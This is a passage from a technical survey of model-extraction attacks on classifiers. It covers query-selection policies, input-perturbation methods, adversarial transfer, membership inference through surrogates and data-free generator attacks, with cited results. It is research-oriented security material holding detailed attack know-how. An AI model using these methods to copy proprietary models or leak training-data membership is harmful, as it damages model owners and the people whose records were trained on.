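The number of queries can also grow quickly with the number of features. By Khouna and colleagues' formula, a model with five cuts on each feature takes at most 71 queries if it has two features, and at most about 121 million if it has ten. They prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the space this way can have a better worst case, relative to an attacker who already knew the model. Querying a corner or a random point of each box instead of its center doesn't change this guarantee. An attacker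 who stops early still has a usable surrogate, because the algorithm gives each unfinished box a provisional label.

### Probabilities from deep networks

For deep networks, probabilities may help much less than equation solving suggests. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) compared labels with full probabilities on two image classifiers, one for ten handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB). They trained surrogates on 5 to 50 real images per class, with no synthetic queries.

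Probabilities raised agreement on test images by 0 to 3 percentage points. Using 50 images per class instead of 5 raised agreement by 23 points for digits, to 93%, and by 29 points for traffic signs, to 47%.

Probabilities did more for transferability, at least when the attacker had enough images. With 5 digits per class, 20% of adversarial examples fooled the victim whether the surrogate had learned from labels or probabilities. With 50 per class, the results were:

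| Adversarial examples that fooled the victim | Labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, any wrong class | 48% | 65% |
| Digits, a wrong class chosen in advance | 16% | 20% |
| Traffic signs, a wrong class chosen in advance | 25% | 35% |

For attacks meant to make the victim give a traffic sign any wrong label, probabilities raised the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, because labels alone already gave 91% with 5 images per class. The surrogate trained on those labels agreed with the victim on only about 18% of ordinary signs. The alterations probably still worked so often because they were large, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range.

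Juuti and colleagues note that the small gain in agreement contrasts with Tramèr and colleagues' results on simpler models. The number of unknown parameters probably explains much of the difference. Tramèr and colleagues' largest network had 2,225 parameters, while the digit classifier had 486,011. Each of the classifier's answers gives nine independent numbers, because its ten probabilities add up to 1. Five hundred images give 4,500 equations, fewer than one for every hundred parameters, and many different networks could satisfy them all. A well-trained network also tends to assign nearly all the probability to one class on ordinary images, so a soft label looks much like a hard one.

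The response format therefore matters most when the attacker knows what kind of model the victim is and can collect about as many numbers as the model has unknown parameters, or when an explanation gives boundary points directly. It can also matter to an attacker who wants adversarial examples. An attacker with a few hundred images who only wants to reproduce a deep network's ordinary predictions would gain more from additional real images than from probabilities.

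## Selecting queries from a pool of real inputs

An attacker copying a loan model can invent applicants freely, but most invented images are random noise, so many attackers on image classifiers collect a pool of real pictures and choose which to submit. The pool is usually far larger than the query budget. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used ImageNet as their pool, a public collection of about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes, and could query only 30,000 of those photographs.

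The usual procedure is a loop like adaptive retraining, except that every query comes from the pool:

1. Submit a small random batch from the pool and record the answers.
2. Train a surrogate on all the answers so far.
3. Run the surrogate on every remaining pool item and give each item a score.
4. Submit the items with the best scores, then return to step 2.

Step 3 requires no queries to the victim, because the attacker runs the surrogate privately. Jindal and colleagues ran ten rounds of 2,700 queries each and set aside the remaining 3,000 answers to check the surrogates during training.

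The scores depend on the surrogate's decision boundary, which may be far from the victim's in early rounds. Sometimes the queries correct this error. If the bank's real threshold is a credit score of 0.70 and the surrogate's is 0.40, the attacker queries applicants near 0.40 and keeps getting "default", so the surrogate's threshold moves up. But some errors can last through every round, depending on the score the attacker uses to select queries.

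### Uncertainty, coverage and disagreement

Random choice ignores the surrogate and gives every pool item the same chance, so it is the natural baseline. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, describe three common scores that favour inputs on which the surrogate is uncertain:

- Least confidence is 1 minus the surrogate's highest class probability. The attacker queries the items with the highest values.
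- Margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. The attacker queries the items with the lowest values.
- Entropy is −Σ p·log2(p), summed over all the classes. The attacker queries the items with the highest values.

The scores can disagree. Suppose that a surrogate with three classes gives these outputs for three pool items:

| Item | Surrogate's probabilities | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
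| A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 bits | 0.97 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| C | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 bits | 0.01 |

Entropy and least confidence both select C, while margin selects B. Item B is on the surrogate's boundary between classes 1 and 2, and the surrogate gives class 3 almost no probability. The victim's label shows which side of that boundary B should be on. Item C is close to where all three regions meet, so its label can correct more than one boundary. However, C might also be a picture that resembles none of the three classes, in which case its label may reveal little about the inputs the attacker cares about.

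Neither score selects A, whose label will probably be class 1. If the victim returned class 2 instead, the attacker would have found a confident mistake by the surrogate. Under the surrogate's probabilities, that answer would carry 6.6 bits, far more than any answer for B or C. Entropy includes this possibility but weights it by only 0.01, the probability the surrogate assigns to it. Entropy therefore predicts the information in the victim's label correctly only if the surrogate's probabilities are right.

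This is why some errors last. The earlier victim has a straight boundary, x1 + 2·x2 = 2, but also returns "negative" inside a circle of radius 0.5 around (2,2). If no query in the initial random batch lands in the circle, the surrogate learns the line and predicts "positive" with high confidence everywhere around (2,2). All three uncertainty scores then rank pool items near the line above items in the circle. If the pool is spread evenly over a square from 0 to 3 on each axis, about 9% of it lies in the circle, so random selection would find the circle after about a dozen queries on average.

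Coverage scores avoid this problem by spreading the queries out. The most common one is k-centre, which Gong, Chen and colleagues define in *INVERSENET*. The attacker measures the distance from each pool item to the nearest item already chosen, then chooses the item with the largest distance. If the pool has credit scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the attacker has already queried 0.1, the next query is 0.9, followed by 0.3. The drawback is that k-centre selects outliers early, whether or not they are useful.

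The result also depends on how the attacker measures distance. Gong and colleagues add up the differences between two images' pixels. Karmakar and Basu compare the surrogate's internal representations of the images, so their version of k-centre depends on how much the surrogate has learned.

Jindal and colleagues instead score each input by how much five different networks, trained on the same answers, disagree about it. They measure disagreement in one of two ways. The "consensus" score averages the five sets of probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. The "voting" score counts how many networks predict each class and takes the entropy of the vote shares.

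If all five networks gave item C the probabilities in the table, the consensus score would be 1.58 bits, but the voting score would be zero because all five would vote for class 1. If three networks were certain of class 1 and two were certain of class 2, both scores would be 0.97 bits. Voting therefore finds inputs where networks trained on the same answers have different boundaries. This approximates tracking the remaining candidates, which an attacker can do exactly for a linear classifier.

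### Comparisons with random choice

The main published tests of these policies date from 2019 to 2024 and use small classifiers, so their accuracy figures may not carry over to current services.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) established the practice of querying a victim with public images unrelated to its training data. It selects images either at random or with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and shifts toward those that earn more reward, to find the images that help most in training the surrogate. *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) selected queries using active-learning scores, including entropy and k-centre.

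Jindal and colleagues reran ActiveThief alongside random choice and their own ensemble. The victims were ResNet-34 networks, a standard design for image classification, trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and CUBS-200 (200 bird species). Every attack drew up to 30,000 queries from ImageNet and received hard labels. The table shows agreement with the victim on test images:

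| Policy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9% | 42.8% | 61.2% | 36.9% |
| ActiveThief, entropy | 75.3% | 40.8% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ActiveThief, k-centre | 75.7% | 42.8% | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| Ensemble, voting | 83.8% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 36.5% |
| Ensemble, consensus | 83.0% | 49.9% | 64.9% | 41.7% |
| Ensemble, consensus with k-centre | 82.6% | 50.4% | 69.7% | 50.2% |

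Entropy did worse than random choice on all four datasets, and k-centre stayed within about a point of random choice. Jindal and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned ActiveThief carefully. But they also offer a plausible explanation that a single surrogate trained on few answers may select noisy images that harm its training.

The ensemble beat random choice by 4 to 7 points with consensus scores. How much of this gain came from better queries is unclear, because the final ensemble also predicts by majority vote, and five networks often predict better than one trained on the same answers. A fair test would train the same five networks on random queries. Voting did slightly worse than random choice on the bird species, while consensus with k-centre did 13 points better. Coverage may matter more with 200 classes, since a policy that keeps selecting from a few confusing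 classes could leave others with hardly any examples.

Karmakar and Basu's policy, also called Marich, combines uncertainty, diversity and known errors. It starts with a random batch and then filters the pool in three stages each round. In one of their experiments the first stage selected 250 items, which makes the steps as follows:

1. Select the 250 pool items with the highest entropy.
2. For each item, compute the gradient of the entropy, which describes how the surrogate's uncertainty would change if each input number changed slightly. Group the gradients into as many clusters as there are classes, and keep the 200 items closest to the cluster centres. This is meant to stop the batch from filling up with near-copies.
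3. Find the past queries on which the surrogate's output differs most from the victim's label. Of the 200 items, query the 160 that are closest to these.

The third stage uses past queries because the attacker cannot measure the mismatch on a new item without paying for its label.

Karmakar and Basu derive the policy from a bound on the information shared by the two models' outputs. The bound is the surrogate's entropy minus its average mismatch with the victim. Maximising it makes sense when training the surrogate, because training should reduce the mismatch. But they also use it to choose queries, and maximising it then favours inputs on which the models already agree. Stage 3 instead favours inputs on which they disagree, so the experiments support the policy better than the derivation does.

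All the victims in those experiments returned hard labels. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on the victim's task, averaged over repeated runs. (The paper's text and tables disagree on some figures, and these come from its detailed tables.)

| Victim | Surrogate | Pool | Queries | Random | Best single score | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 46.9% | 52.6% (margin) | 74.0% |
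| Digits, logistic regression | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 69.2% | 79.1% (entropy) | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Small network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 40.7% | 42.1% (least confidence) | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Pretrained ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.5% | 70.7% (k-centre) | 71.7% |

Marich had the highest accuracy in every row, beating random choice by 1 to 27 points. On a news classifier built on BERT, 474 queries gave 85% accuracy with Marich and 79% with entropy, but the standard deviations were 6 and 13 points, so that lead is less certain.

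The last two rows of the table have the same victim, pool and budget. With the small surrogate, Marich gained 15 points over random choice. With a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet, it gained about 1 point, which is less than the 2-point standard deviation of the random runs. Switching to the pretrained surrogate while still choosing queries at random gained 30 points, twice what the best policy gained with the small one.

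The pool also mattered. Letters look more like digits than photographs of aeroplanes and cats do, yet random choice did 22 points better with the photographs, on about half as many queries. (In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the data that helped was in-distribution.)

### Architecture, pretraining and the training recipe

*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents E3, a method that chooses every query before submitting any. A language model compares the names of ImageNet's classes with those of the victim's classes, and the attacker draws more photographs from the ImageNet classes whose names are similar. If the victim recognises trucks, the attacker might submit many pictures of fire engines and few of mushrooms. The method requires the names of the victim's classes but never has to rescore the pool.

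Against a CIFAR-10 victim that was 95.0% accurate, E3 reached 94.4% with 100,000 queries. Marich reached 90.7% with the same budget and took more than twice as long to run. On CIFAR-100, E3 reached 72.3% and Marich reached 69.5%. The attacker in this study receives full probabilities, whereas Karmakar and Basu designed Marich for hard labels.

E3 also trains the surrogate differently, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing by class name is better than choosing by entropy. It trains on shrunken crops of the images until the last stage, when it returns to full size. It also uses temperature scaling, which gives more weight to small differences among the unlikely classes. The attacker takes the logarithm of each of the victim's probabilities, divides it by a number called the temperature, and converts the results back into probabilities. With a temperature of 2, the answer (0.98, 0.015,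 0.005) becomes about (0.84, 0.10, 0.06). Zhu and colleagues used temperatures of 100 and 1,000. Temperature scaling partly offsets the tendency of well-trained networks to put nearly all the probability on one class, but it requires a service that returns enough decimal places.

Another experiment with E3 shows how much the training recipe contributes. The attacker had in-distribution images, so E3 did not use class names to choose queries. With 50,000 queries to the same CIFAR-10 victim, Knockoff Nets reached 91.6%. E3 reached 94.1% with temperature scaling but without the shrunken images, and 95.5% with the full training recipe, slightly more than the victim's own accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 test with ImageNet queries, however, leaving out the shrunken images raised E3's accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%.

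Across the two papers, Marich's accuracy against CIFAR-10 victims was 56%, 72% and 91%, in tests that differed in surrogate, budget and victim responses. That 35-point range is much wider than most gaps between policies within a single experiment, so a policy's reported accuracy is a poor measure of the policy itself.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, varied these factors more systematically. They combined three surrogate architectures, three data sources, five budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries and four query policies into 180 attacks, and ran each against three CIFAR-10 victims that returned hard labels. The data sources were CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a similar but more varied collection) and images from a generative model.

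They found that the victim's accuracy limits the surrogate's fidelity, because surrogates reproduced the victim's correct labels much more reliably than its mistakes. A surrogate that matched every correct label and no mistakes would have 92% fidelity to their weakest victim and 97% to their strongest. This is probably because a surrogate can infer many correct labels from what pictures of a class have in common, while the victim's mistakes are harder to guess without querying it in the region where they occur. Since fidelity depends on the victim's accuracy, it is also risky to compare policies across papers whose victims differ in accuracy.

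They also advise attackers to choose an architecture that suits the complexity of their own data rather than one that matches the victim's size. Attacks were more effective with data more complex than the victim's training set, and generally less effective with simpler data. Attackers with simpler data also tended to overestimate their success. Pretraining mattered for both the surrogate and the victim, since surrogates trained from scratch did better against a victim trained from scratch than against a pretrained one.

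### Whether queries must lie near the boundary

Many papers on defences assume that attackers concentrate their queries near the decision boundary. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that an attacker must query there to get a better copy. It studies graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network.

They say their experiments support this claim, but the main experiments instead test whether an owner can recognise a stolen copy. The owner selects a set of nodes near the victim's boundary, called a signature, and checks whether a suspect model gives them the same labels as the victim does. The researchers trained 15 surrogates on the victim's answers and 15 other models independently. They calculated how often a randomly chosen surrogate matched the signature better than a randomly chosen independent model.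 A useless signature would score 50%. For one network design, the scores ranged from 76% to nearly 100% across seven datasets.

These results suggest that a surrogate picks up details of the victim's boundary that an independently trained model usually lacks. The comparison did not vary the queries' distance from the boundary, so it does not show where an attacker has to query to capture these details. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical attackers, one restricted to nodes near the victim's boundary and the other to nodes far from it. Researchers could run this test because they own the victim and can measure the distances.

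Other results count against the claim, at least for image classifiers. In Jindal and colleagues' experiments, random queries produced better copies than the entropy policy, which selects inputs the surrogate is uncertain about. This is only indirect evidence, because those inputs may not have been near the victim's boundary.

Gong and colleagues' 2021 attack instead starts with k-centre selection, then chooses the pool images farthest from the surrogate's boundary. It measures distance by how much it must alter an image to change the surrogate's label. The attack also uses the victim's answers to train a second network that reconstructs a typical image of each class, and then queries varied copies of those images. Gong and colleagues report higher agreement with the victim than Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief achieved on the same query budget. This shows that an attack can work well without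 seeking out the boundary, but it doesn't prove that distant queries are better, because the reconstructed images may account for most of the improvement.

The best place to query probably changes as the surrogate improves. A hard label exposes an error only if the two models disagree on that input. In the one-score bank example, the victim's threshold is 0.70 and the surrogate's is 0.40, so they disagree on every score in between, and a query at 0.55 exposes the error without being close to either threshold. Once the surrogate's threshold reaches 0.69, only a query between 0.69 and 0.70 can expose the remaining error. An attacker who wants very high fidelity therefore eventually needs labels close to the victim's boundary, although these are the least reliable labels if the victim's outputs are random. Attackers can stop much earlier if a rough copy is enough.

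## Perturbing known inputs

An attacker with only a few real inputs has no pool to choose from, but can make new queries by altering those inputs slightly. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known way to do this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They wanted a surrogate for making adversarial examples, and assumed that the attacker sees only hard labels and starts with a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit. They first tried querying random noise, but the surrogates didn't learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the victim handles.

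Papernot and colleagues' method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, works in rounds. In each round, the attacker gets the victim's labels for the seeds, trains a surrogate on them, and makes a copy of each seed, shifted a small step in a direction that changes the surrogate's prediction. The attacker then adds these copies to the seeds for the next round. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each of a model's outputs changes with each of its input numbers.

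### One input through a round

Later papers usually write the step as

x' = x + λ·sign(∇L)

L is the surrogate's loss, the negative log of the probability it assigns to the victim's label. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, so every input value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly λ. The step lowers the probability that the surrogate assigns to the victim's label.

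Suppose the victim's score is x1 + 2·x2 − 2 and a half-trained surrogate's score is x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1. At one seed, (1.2, 0.5), the victim's score is 0.2, so it returns "positive". The surrogate's score is 0.45, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.61, so the two models agree.

Raising either input would make the surrogate more confident and lower its loss, so both components of the gradient are negative, about (−0.39, −0.19), and their signs are (−1, −1). With λ = 0.1, the new query is (1.1, 0.4). The victim's score there is −0.1, so it returns "negative", but the surrogate's score is 0.3, so it still predicts "positive". Retraining should correct this error by moving the surrogate's boundary to between the two points.

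This worked in one step because the seed was close to the victim's boundary. A seed at (3,3) would need 24 steps to cross the boundary, because its victim score starts at 7 and falls by 0.3 per step.

In the next round, the method can waste queries by repeating earlier ones. The label at (1.1, 0.4) is "negative", so if the surrogate's weights are still positive, the step away from that label leads back to the seed at (1.2, 0.5), and the seed's own step leads to (1.1, 0.4) again. Juuti and colleagues saw a similar problem when they took six steps on a toy problem with two inputs and three classes. The new points began to overlap after the first step unless retraining changed the surrogate enough between steps. With images, retraining will usually reverse the sign for some pixels, so exact repeats should be rare, but many queries may still be near-copies.

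The set also doubles every round, so 100 seeds become 102,400 inputs after ten rounds. Papernot and colleagues limited this growth by extending only a random sample of the inputs in later rounds, which cut 102,400 queries to 3,600. In their tests on a neural network that classifies digits, the sampling lowered the surrogate's agreement with the victim from 89% to 83%.

Papernot and colleagues' original formula adds λ times the sign of the gradient of the surrogate's output for the victim's label, while the later one uses the gradient of the surrogate's loss. The output rises where the loss falls, so an original step with a positive λ moves the input deeper into its current class. In the example, the input would move to (1.3, 0.6), away from the boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that switching λ between positive and negative every few rounds raised agreement from 78% to 89%. They suggest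 this helps because steps in one direction eventually push pixels out of their allowed range, and the attacker then has to clip them. Another likely reason is that, under their formula, the negative steps move inputs toward the boundary.

"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested its attack on a digit classifier trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. Starting from 150 real digits, six rounds of perturbing inputs and querying the victim raised the surrogate's accuracy from 25% to 81%, and 84% of the adversarial examples made on the surrogate fooled the victim. When the attack started instead from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate was only 67% accurate, but 79% of its adversarial examples still fooled the victim. The starting images therefore don't have to come from the victim's dataset, at least for a task as simple as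 reading digits. However, the adversarial examples required large changes to pixel values, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

### Other ways to move an input

Papernot's step is the same as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way to make adversarial examples. Juuti and colleagues built three further query policies around it:

- N I-FGSM ("non-targeted iterative FGSM") takes several small steps away from the current class and recalculates the gradient after each one. A limit ε caps the total change to any input number.
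- T-RND I-FGSM also takes several small steps, but it picks another class at random and moves toward that class. A picture of a 4 might move toward 9 in one copy and toward 0 in another.
- COLOR ignores the surrogate. It adds or subtracts a fixed amount across a whole colour channel, with the sign chosen at random. A grey picture only gets brighter or darker, while a colour picture can also change its tint.

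The two policies that move away from the current class tend to find whichever boundary is easiest to reach. If nearly every 4 turns into a 9, the attacker will learn where the victim separates 4 from 9 but little about where it separates 4 from 0. Ten classes form 45 pairs, any of which may share a boundary, and random targets spread the queries over more of these boundaries.

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) query the victim with adversarial examples made using a surrogate, a network that someone else has already trained on a large image collection. In each round, the attacker alters fresh images until the surrogate changes its label, and favours those about which the surrogate is least confident. The victim labels these, and the attacker retrains only the surrogate's last few layers on them. Their own method of altering images, FeatureFool, makes the surrogate's internal representation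 of an image more like that of an image from another class and less like that of the original, while keeping the visible change small. They hoped that this would also give more variety than ordinary uncertainty sampling, which tends to pick similar inputs.

Yu and colleagues argue that adversarial examples made on the surrogate lie roughly on the victim's boundary, and that this is why the attack needs few queries. In their simplified case, the boundary is flat and each input has p numbers, so p points on the boundary are enough to fix it. This holds if the attacker knows the points are on the boundary. But these examples are near the surrogate's boundary, which may be far from the victim's in early rounds, and the attacker can't tell the distance from a hard label.

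They report that their attack used about 3,000 queries and reached high accuracy, while Papernot's used about 7,000 and reached low accuracy. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the choice of queries. Their surrogate was pretrained, while Papernot's was trained from scratch, and in Karmakar and Basu's experiments using a pretrained surrogate raised accuracy by 30 points even with random queries.

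### Comparing the four policies

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, ran Papernot's step (in its later form) and Juuti and colleagues' three policies against the same victims. The figures here are for their deterministic victims, which always give the same label to the same input. (They also attacked victims with random outputs.) Each attacker had 100 seeds, ten per class, and 102,400 queries that returned hard labels. The surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, which favours the attacker. The table gives agreement on test images, averaged over three runs:

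| Policy | Largest change per round | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's step | 0.10 | 96.1% | 77.5% | 24.4% |
| N I-FGSM | 0.03 | 87.0% | 78.7% | 22.6% |
| T-RND I-FGSM | 0.25 | 98.4% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| COLOR | 0.10 | 83.4% | 72.8% | 30.7% |

T-RND I-FGSM did best on digits and clothing, as we would expect if reaching many class regions matters more than reaching the nearest boundary. But it may also have done best because its queries could move two and a half times as far from the starting image as Papernot's, and eight times as far as N I-FGSM's (second column). It also made nine copies of each new image instead of one, so it used up the budget in four rounds instead of ten.

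Juuti and colleagues had earlier compared the policies on digits with equal step sizes. N I-FGSM came within 0.1 percentage points of Papernot's step, so its 9-point deficit in the newer study probably comes from its small steps. Random targets raised agreement by less than 1 point, though Papernot's step already gave 96%, which left little room for improvement. Still, for ordinary test digits, the choice of target seems to matter less than the distance moved.

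Most of the benefit also comes early. In separate runs on digits, Moshruba and Parsa found that the 100 seeds alone gave 72% agreement. Agreement reached 90% after 800 queries with Papernot's step, and the remaining 101,600 queries added about 6 points. Real images are more effective, and Juuti and colleagues reached 93% with 500 real digits alone.

No policy got above 31% on CIFAR-10, although the victim was 80% accurate and guessing would give about 10%. The likely reason is that 102,400 altered copies of 100 photographs still show only 100 scenes. Handwritten 7s look much alike, so ten of them and their variations cover a good part of the victim's likely inputs for that digit. Ten photographs of dogs leave out most breeds, poses and backgrounds, which small changes to the pixels can't add. Jindal and colleagues reached 77% agreement with a CIFAR-10 victim by submitting 30,000 random ImageNet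 photographs. They used different networks, but the gap is so large that the variety of images probably explains much of it.

COLOR did best on the CIFAR-10 photographs but worst on images of random pixels, where it agreed with the victim only 15% of the time. The three gradient policies agreed with the victim on 60% to 65% of the random images, more than twice their score on photographs. A gradient step changes neighbouring pixels in different directions, which adds something like static, whereas a colour shift leaves a smooth picture smooth. Each surrogate may have done best on the kind of image that its queries resembled.

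### Why transfer is harder than agreement

High agreement doesn't guarantee transfer, because most test images are far from any boundary. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.70, the surrogate's is 0.60, and nearly all applicants score below 0.4 or above 0.9. The two models agree on all of these applicants. But if the attacker uses the surrogate to raise a rejected applicant's score just past the surrogate's threshold, to 0.61, the bank's model will still predict "default".

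With many inputs, the direction of the change matters too. An attacker makes an adversarial example by following the surrogate's gradient, so the example works best on the victim if the victim's gradient has the same signs. Papernot and colleagues compared these signs on 10,000 test digits. The signs matched more often than chance, mainly for pixels near the centre of the image, and the match improved over the rounds. Adversarial examples from surrogates with fewer matching signs also transferred to the victim less often.

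Moshruba and Parsa made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.25. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the victim's label changes at all, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim returns a particular wrong class, chosen at random beforehand.

| Policy | Digits, any other class | Digits, chosen class | Clothing, any other class | Clothing, chosen class |
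|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's step | 52.7% | 11.4% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| N I-FGSM | 12.0% | 1.0% | 73.3% | 24.3% |
| T-RND I-FGSM | 71.2% | 50.3% | 85.5% | 53.7% |
| COLOR | 25.2% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 12.1% |

On digits, Papernot's step and T-RND I-FGSM differ by 2 points in test agreement but by 39 points in targeted transfer. The N I-FGSM surrogate matched the victim's label on 87% of ordinary digits, but adversarial examples made with it rarely fooled the victim. Juuti and colleagues fooled their own digit classifiers at similar rates using random noise with the same nominal limit, which produced any other class 7.5% of the time and a chosen class 1.0% of the time.

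Targeted transfer is harder because the altered input must land in a chosen class as well as leave its own, so the surrogate must correctly predict which class lies across the boundary in that direction. If every altered digit left its class and landed in one of the other nine at random, 11.1% would land in the chosen class. With Papernot's step, 11.4% did, though many of the digits probably never left their original class.

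The CIFAR-10 results show that the non-targeted figure can be misleading. Between 44% and 51% of those adversarial examples changed the victim's label, even though the surrogates agreed with the victim on less than a third of ordinary photographs. Only 2% to 6% changed the label to the chosen class.

T-RND I-FGSM's targeted score is a poor guide to how well random targets work in general. Its queries had the same limit on total change, and the same number of steps, as the adversarial examples in the test, so the surrogate had trained on the victim's answers to almost exactly the kind of image on which the researchers later tested it. This approach is sensible for an attacker who wants adversarial examples.

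In Juuti and colleagues' digit experiments, Papernot's original procedure achieved 11% targeted transfer. Tuning the surrogate's training while keeping the same step raised this to 28%, using random targets with repeated steps raised it to 33%, and larger steps raised it to about 39%. By this rough breakdown, more than half of the gain came from the surrogate's training rather than the queries.

Their traffic-sign results show that an attacker may have to choose between the two goals. COLOR gave the highest test agreement of any policy, 64% against 40% for Papernot's step, on a measure that counts all 43 kinds of sign equally. It also gave the lowest targeted transfer, about 10% against 59%. Photographs of signs vary widely in brightness and contrast, so colour shifts probably helped the surrogate recognise ordinary signs under different lighting, but did little to help it learn which small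 changes switch the victim's prediction from one sign to another.

### Inferring who was in the training data

A surrogate may also copy what the victim's boundary reveals about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, for example whether a hospital's model was trained on a certain patient's stay. When a model has memorised its training records, they tend to lie farther from its boundary than other records do, so an attacker can infer membership by measuring how much a record must change before its label does. With hard labels alone, this takes about 10,000 queries per record in the attack that *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) uses for comparison. *LoMime* instead uses one set of victim queries to train a surrogate, then measures all the distances on the surrogate.

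Their victims are small neural networks trained on tables of places visited, purchases and hospital stays. The attacker starts with real records numbering about a tenth of the victim's training set. In each round it makes four copies of every record and randomly flips each yes-or-no feature with a probability between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the dataset. The surrogate only helps to choose which altered records to submit, using the three stages of Karmakar and Basu's policy: high entropy, variety, and closeness to past mistakes.

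The attacker then needs a cut-off distance. Oksuz and colleagues generate random records, measure how far each is from the surrogate's boundary, and take the largest distance. Records beyond it should be members. (The paper's formula has the inequality the other way round, which must be a slip, since it would count every one of those random records as a member.)

| Victim | Queries | Agreement with victim | Membership accuracy, surrogate | Membership accuracy, victim itself |
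|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 88.7% |
| Places | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchases | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| Purchases | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Hospital stays | 100,000 | 78.0% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| Hospital stays | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

With the largest budgets, the surrogates for places and purchases revealed membership about as well as the victims did. The hospital surrogate was 4 points worse than its victim, and the gap was clearest when the attacker could tolerate few false alarms. Each hospital record has 6,170 features, compared with 446 for places and 600 for purchases, so the hospital surrogate's boundary can be wrong in many more directions.

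Testing about 100 records directly takes a million queries, so the surrogate saves queries only for an attacker who wants to check more records than that. The victims were also easy targets because Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted them, so they were right on nearly all their training records but on only 54% to 66% of new ones. An attacker who knows a record's true label can send a single query and guess "member" if the victim classifies the record correctly. If half the records are members, this rule would be correct about 70% of the time for places, 67% for purchases and 73% for hospital stays. The surrogates built with 100,000 queries barely beat this rule for purchases and did worse for hospital stays.

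## Generating queries without any data

Some attackers have no images to alter or choose from. Submitting random pixels usually fails against classifiers of photographs. When Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi tried it on a CIFAR-10 victim in *MAZE* (2020), their surrogate classified 10% of test images correctly, the same as guessing. Data-free attacks therefore usually train a second network, called a generator, to make better queries.

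### A generator and a surrogate in competition

MAZE and DFME, the attack that Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) describe in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, use nearly the same method. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The victim V and the surrogate S both classify this image, and a loss L measures how much their outputs differ. The attack's objective is

min over S, max over G, of E[L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))]

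where E is the average over random choices of z. The attacker alternates between two kinds of update. One changes the generator's weights to increase the disagreement, and the other changes the surrogate's weights to reduce it on newly generated images. As the surrogate's errors disappear in one region, the generator's images should shift to regions where errors remain. The images don't need to look like anything, because the objective doesn't compare them with real photographs.

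Unlike uncertainty scores, this objective favours queries on which the surrogate is confidently wrong, because its disagreement with the victim is greatest there. But the attacker improves the generator in small steps, so the generator will find a distant mistake only if disagreement rises along the path from its current queries to that mistake.

MAZE measures disagreement with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much two sets of probabilities differ. Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between the two models' logits. They argue that the KL divergence gives the generator too weak a training signal once the surrogate resembles the victim. Switching to logits raised their surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

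Most services return probabilities, but the attacker can usually recover the logits. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. The logits of the tested networks average almost exactly zero, so subtracting the average logarithm from each one gives nearly the original logits. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 produce probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting their average, −2.14, gives 2, 0 and −2 again.

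### Estimating a gradient with queries

The attacker can train the surrogate on the victim's answers alone. Training the generator also requires the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the image. Part of this gradient depends on the victim's weights, which the attacker can't see, so both attacks estimate it by finite differences:

estimated gradient = (1/m) · Σ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ

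Here x is the image, d is the number of input values and ε is the step size, 0.001 in both attacks. Each of the m vectors uᵢ is a random direction of length 1. The attacker takes a step of size ε along each uᵢ, measures how fast the disagreement changes, and averages the results.

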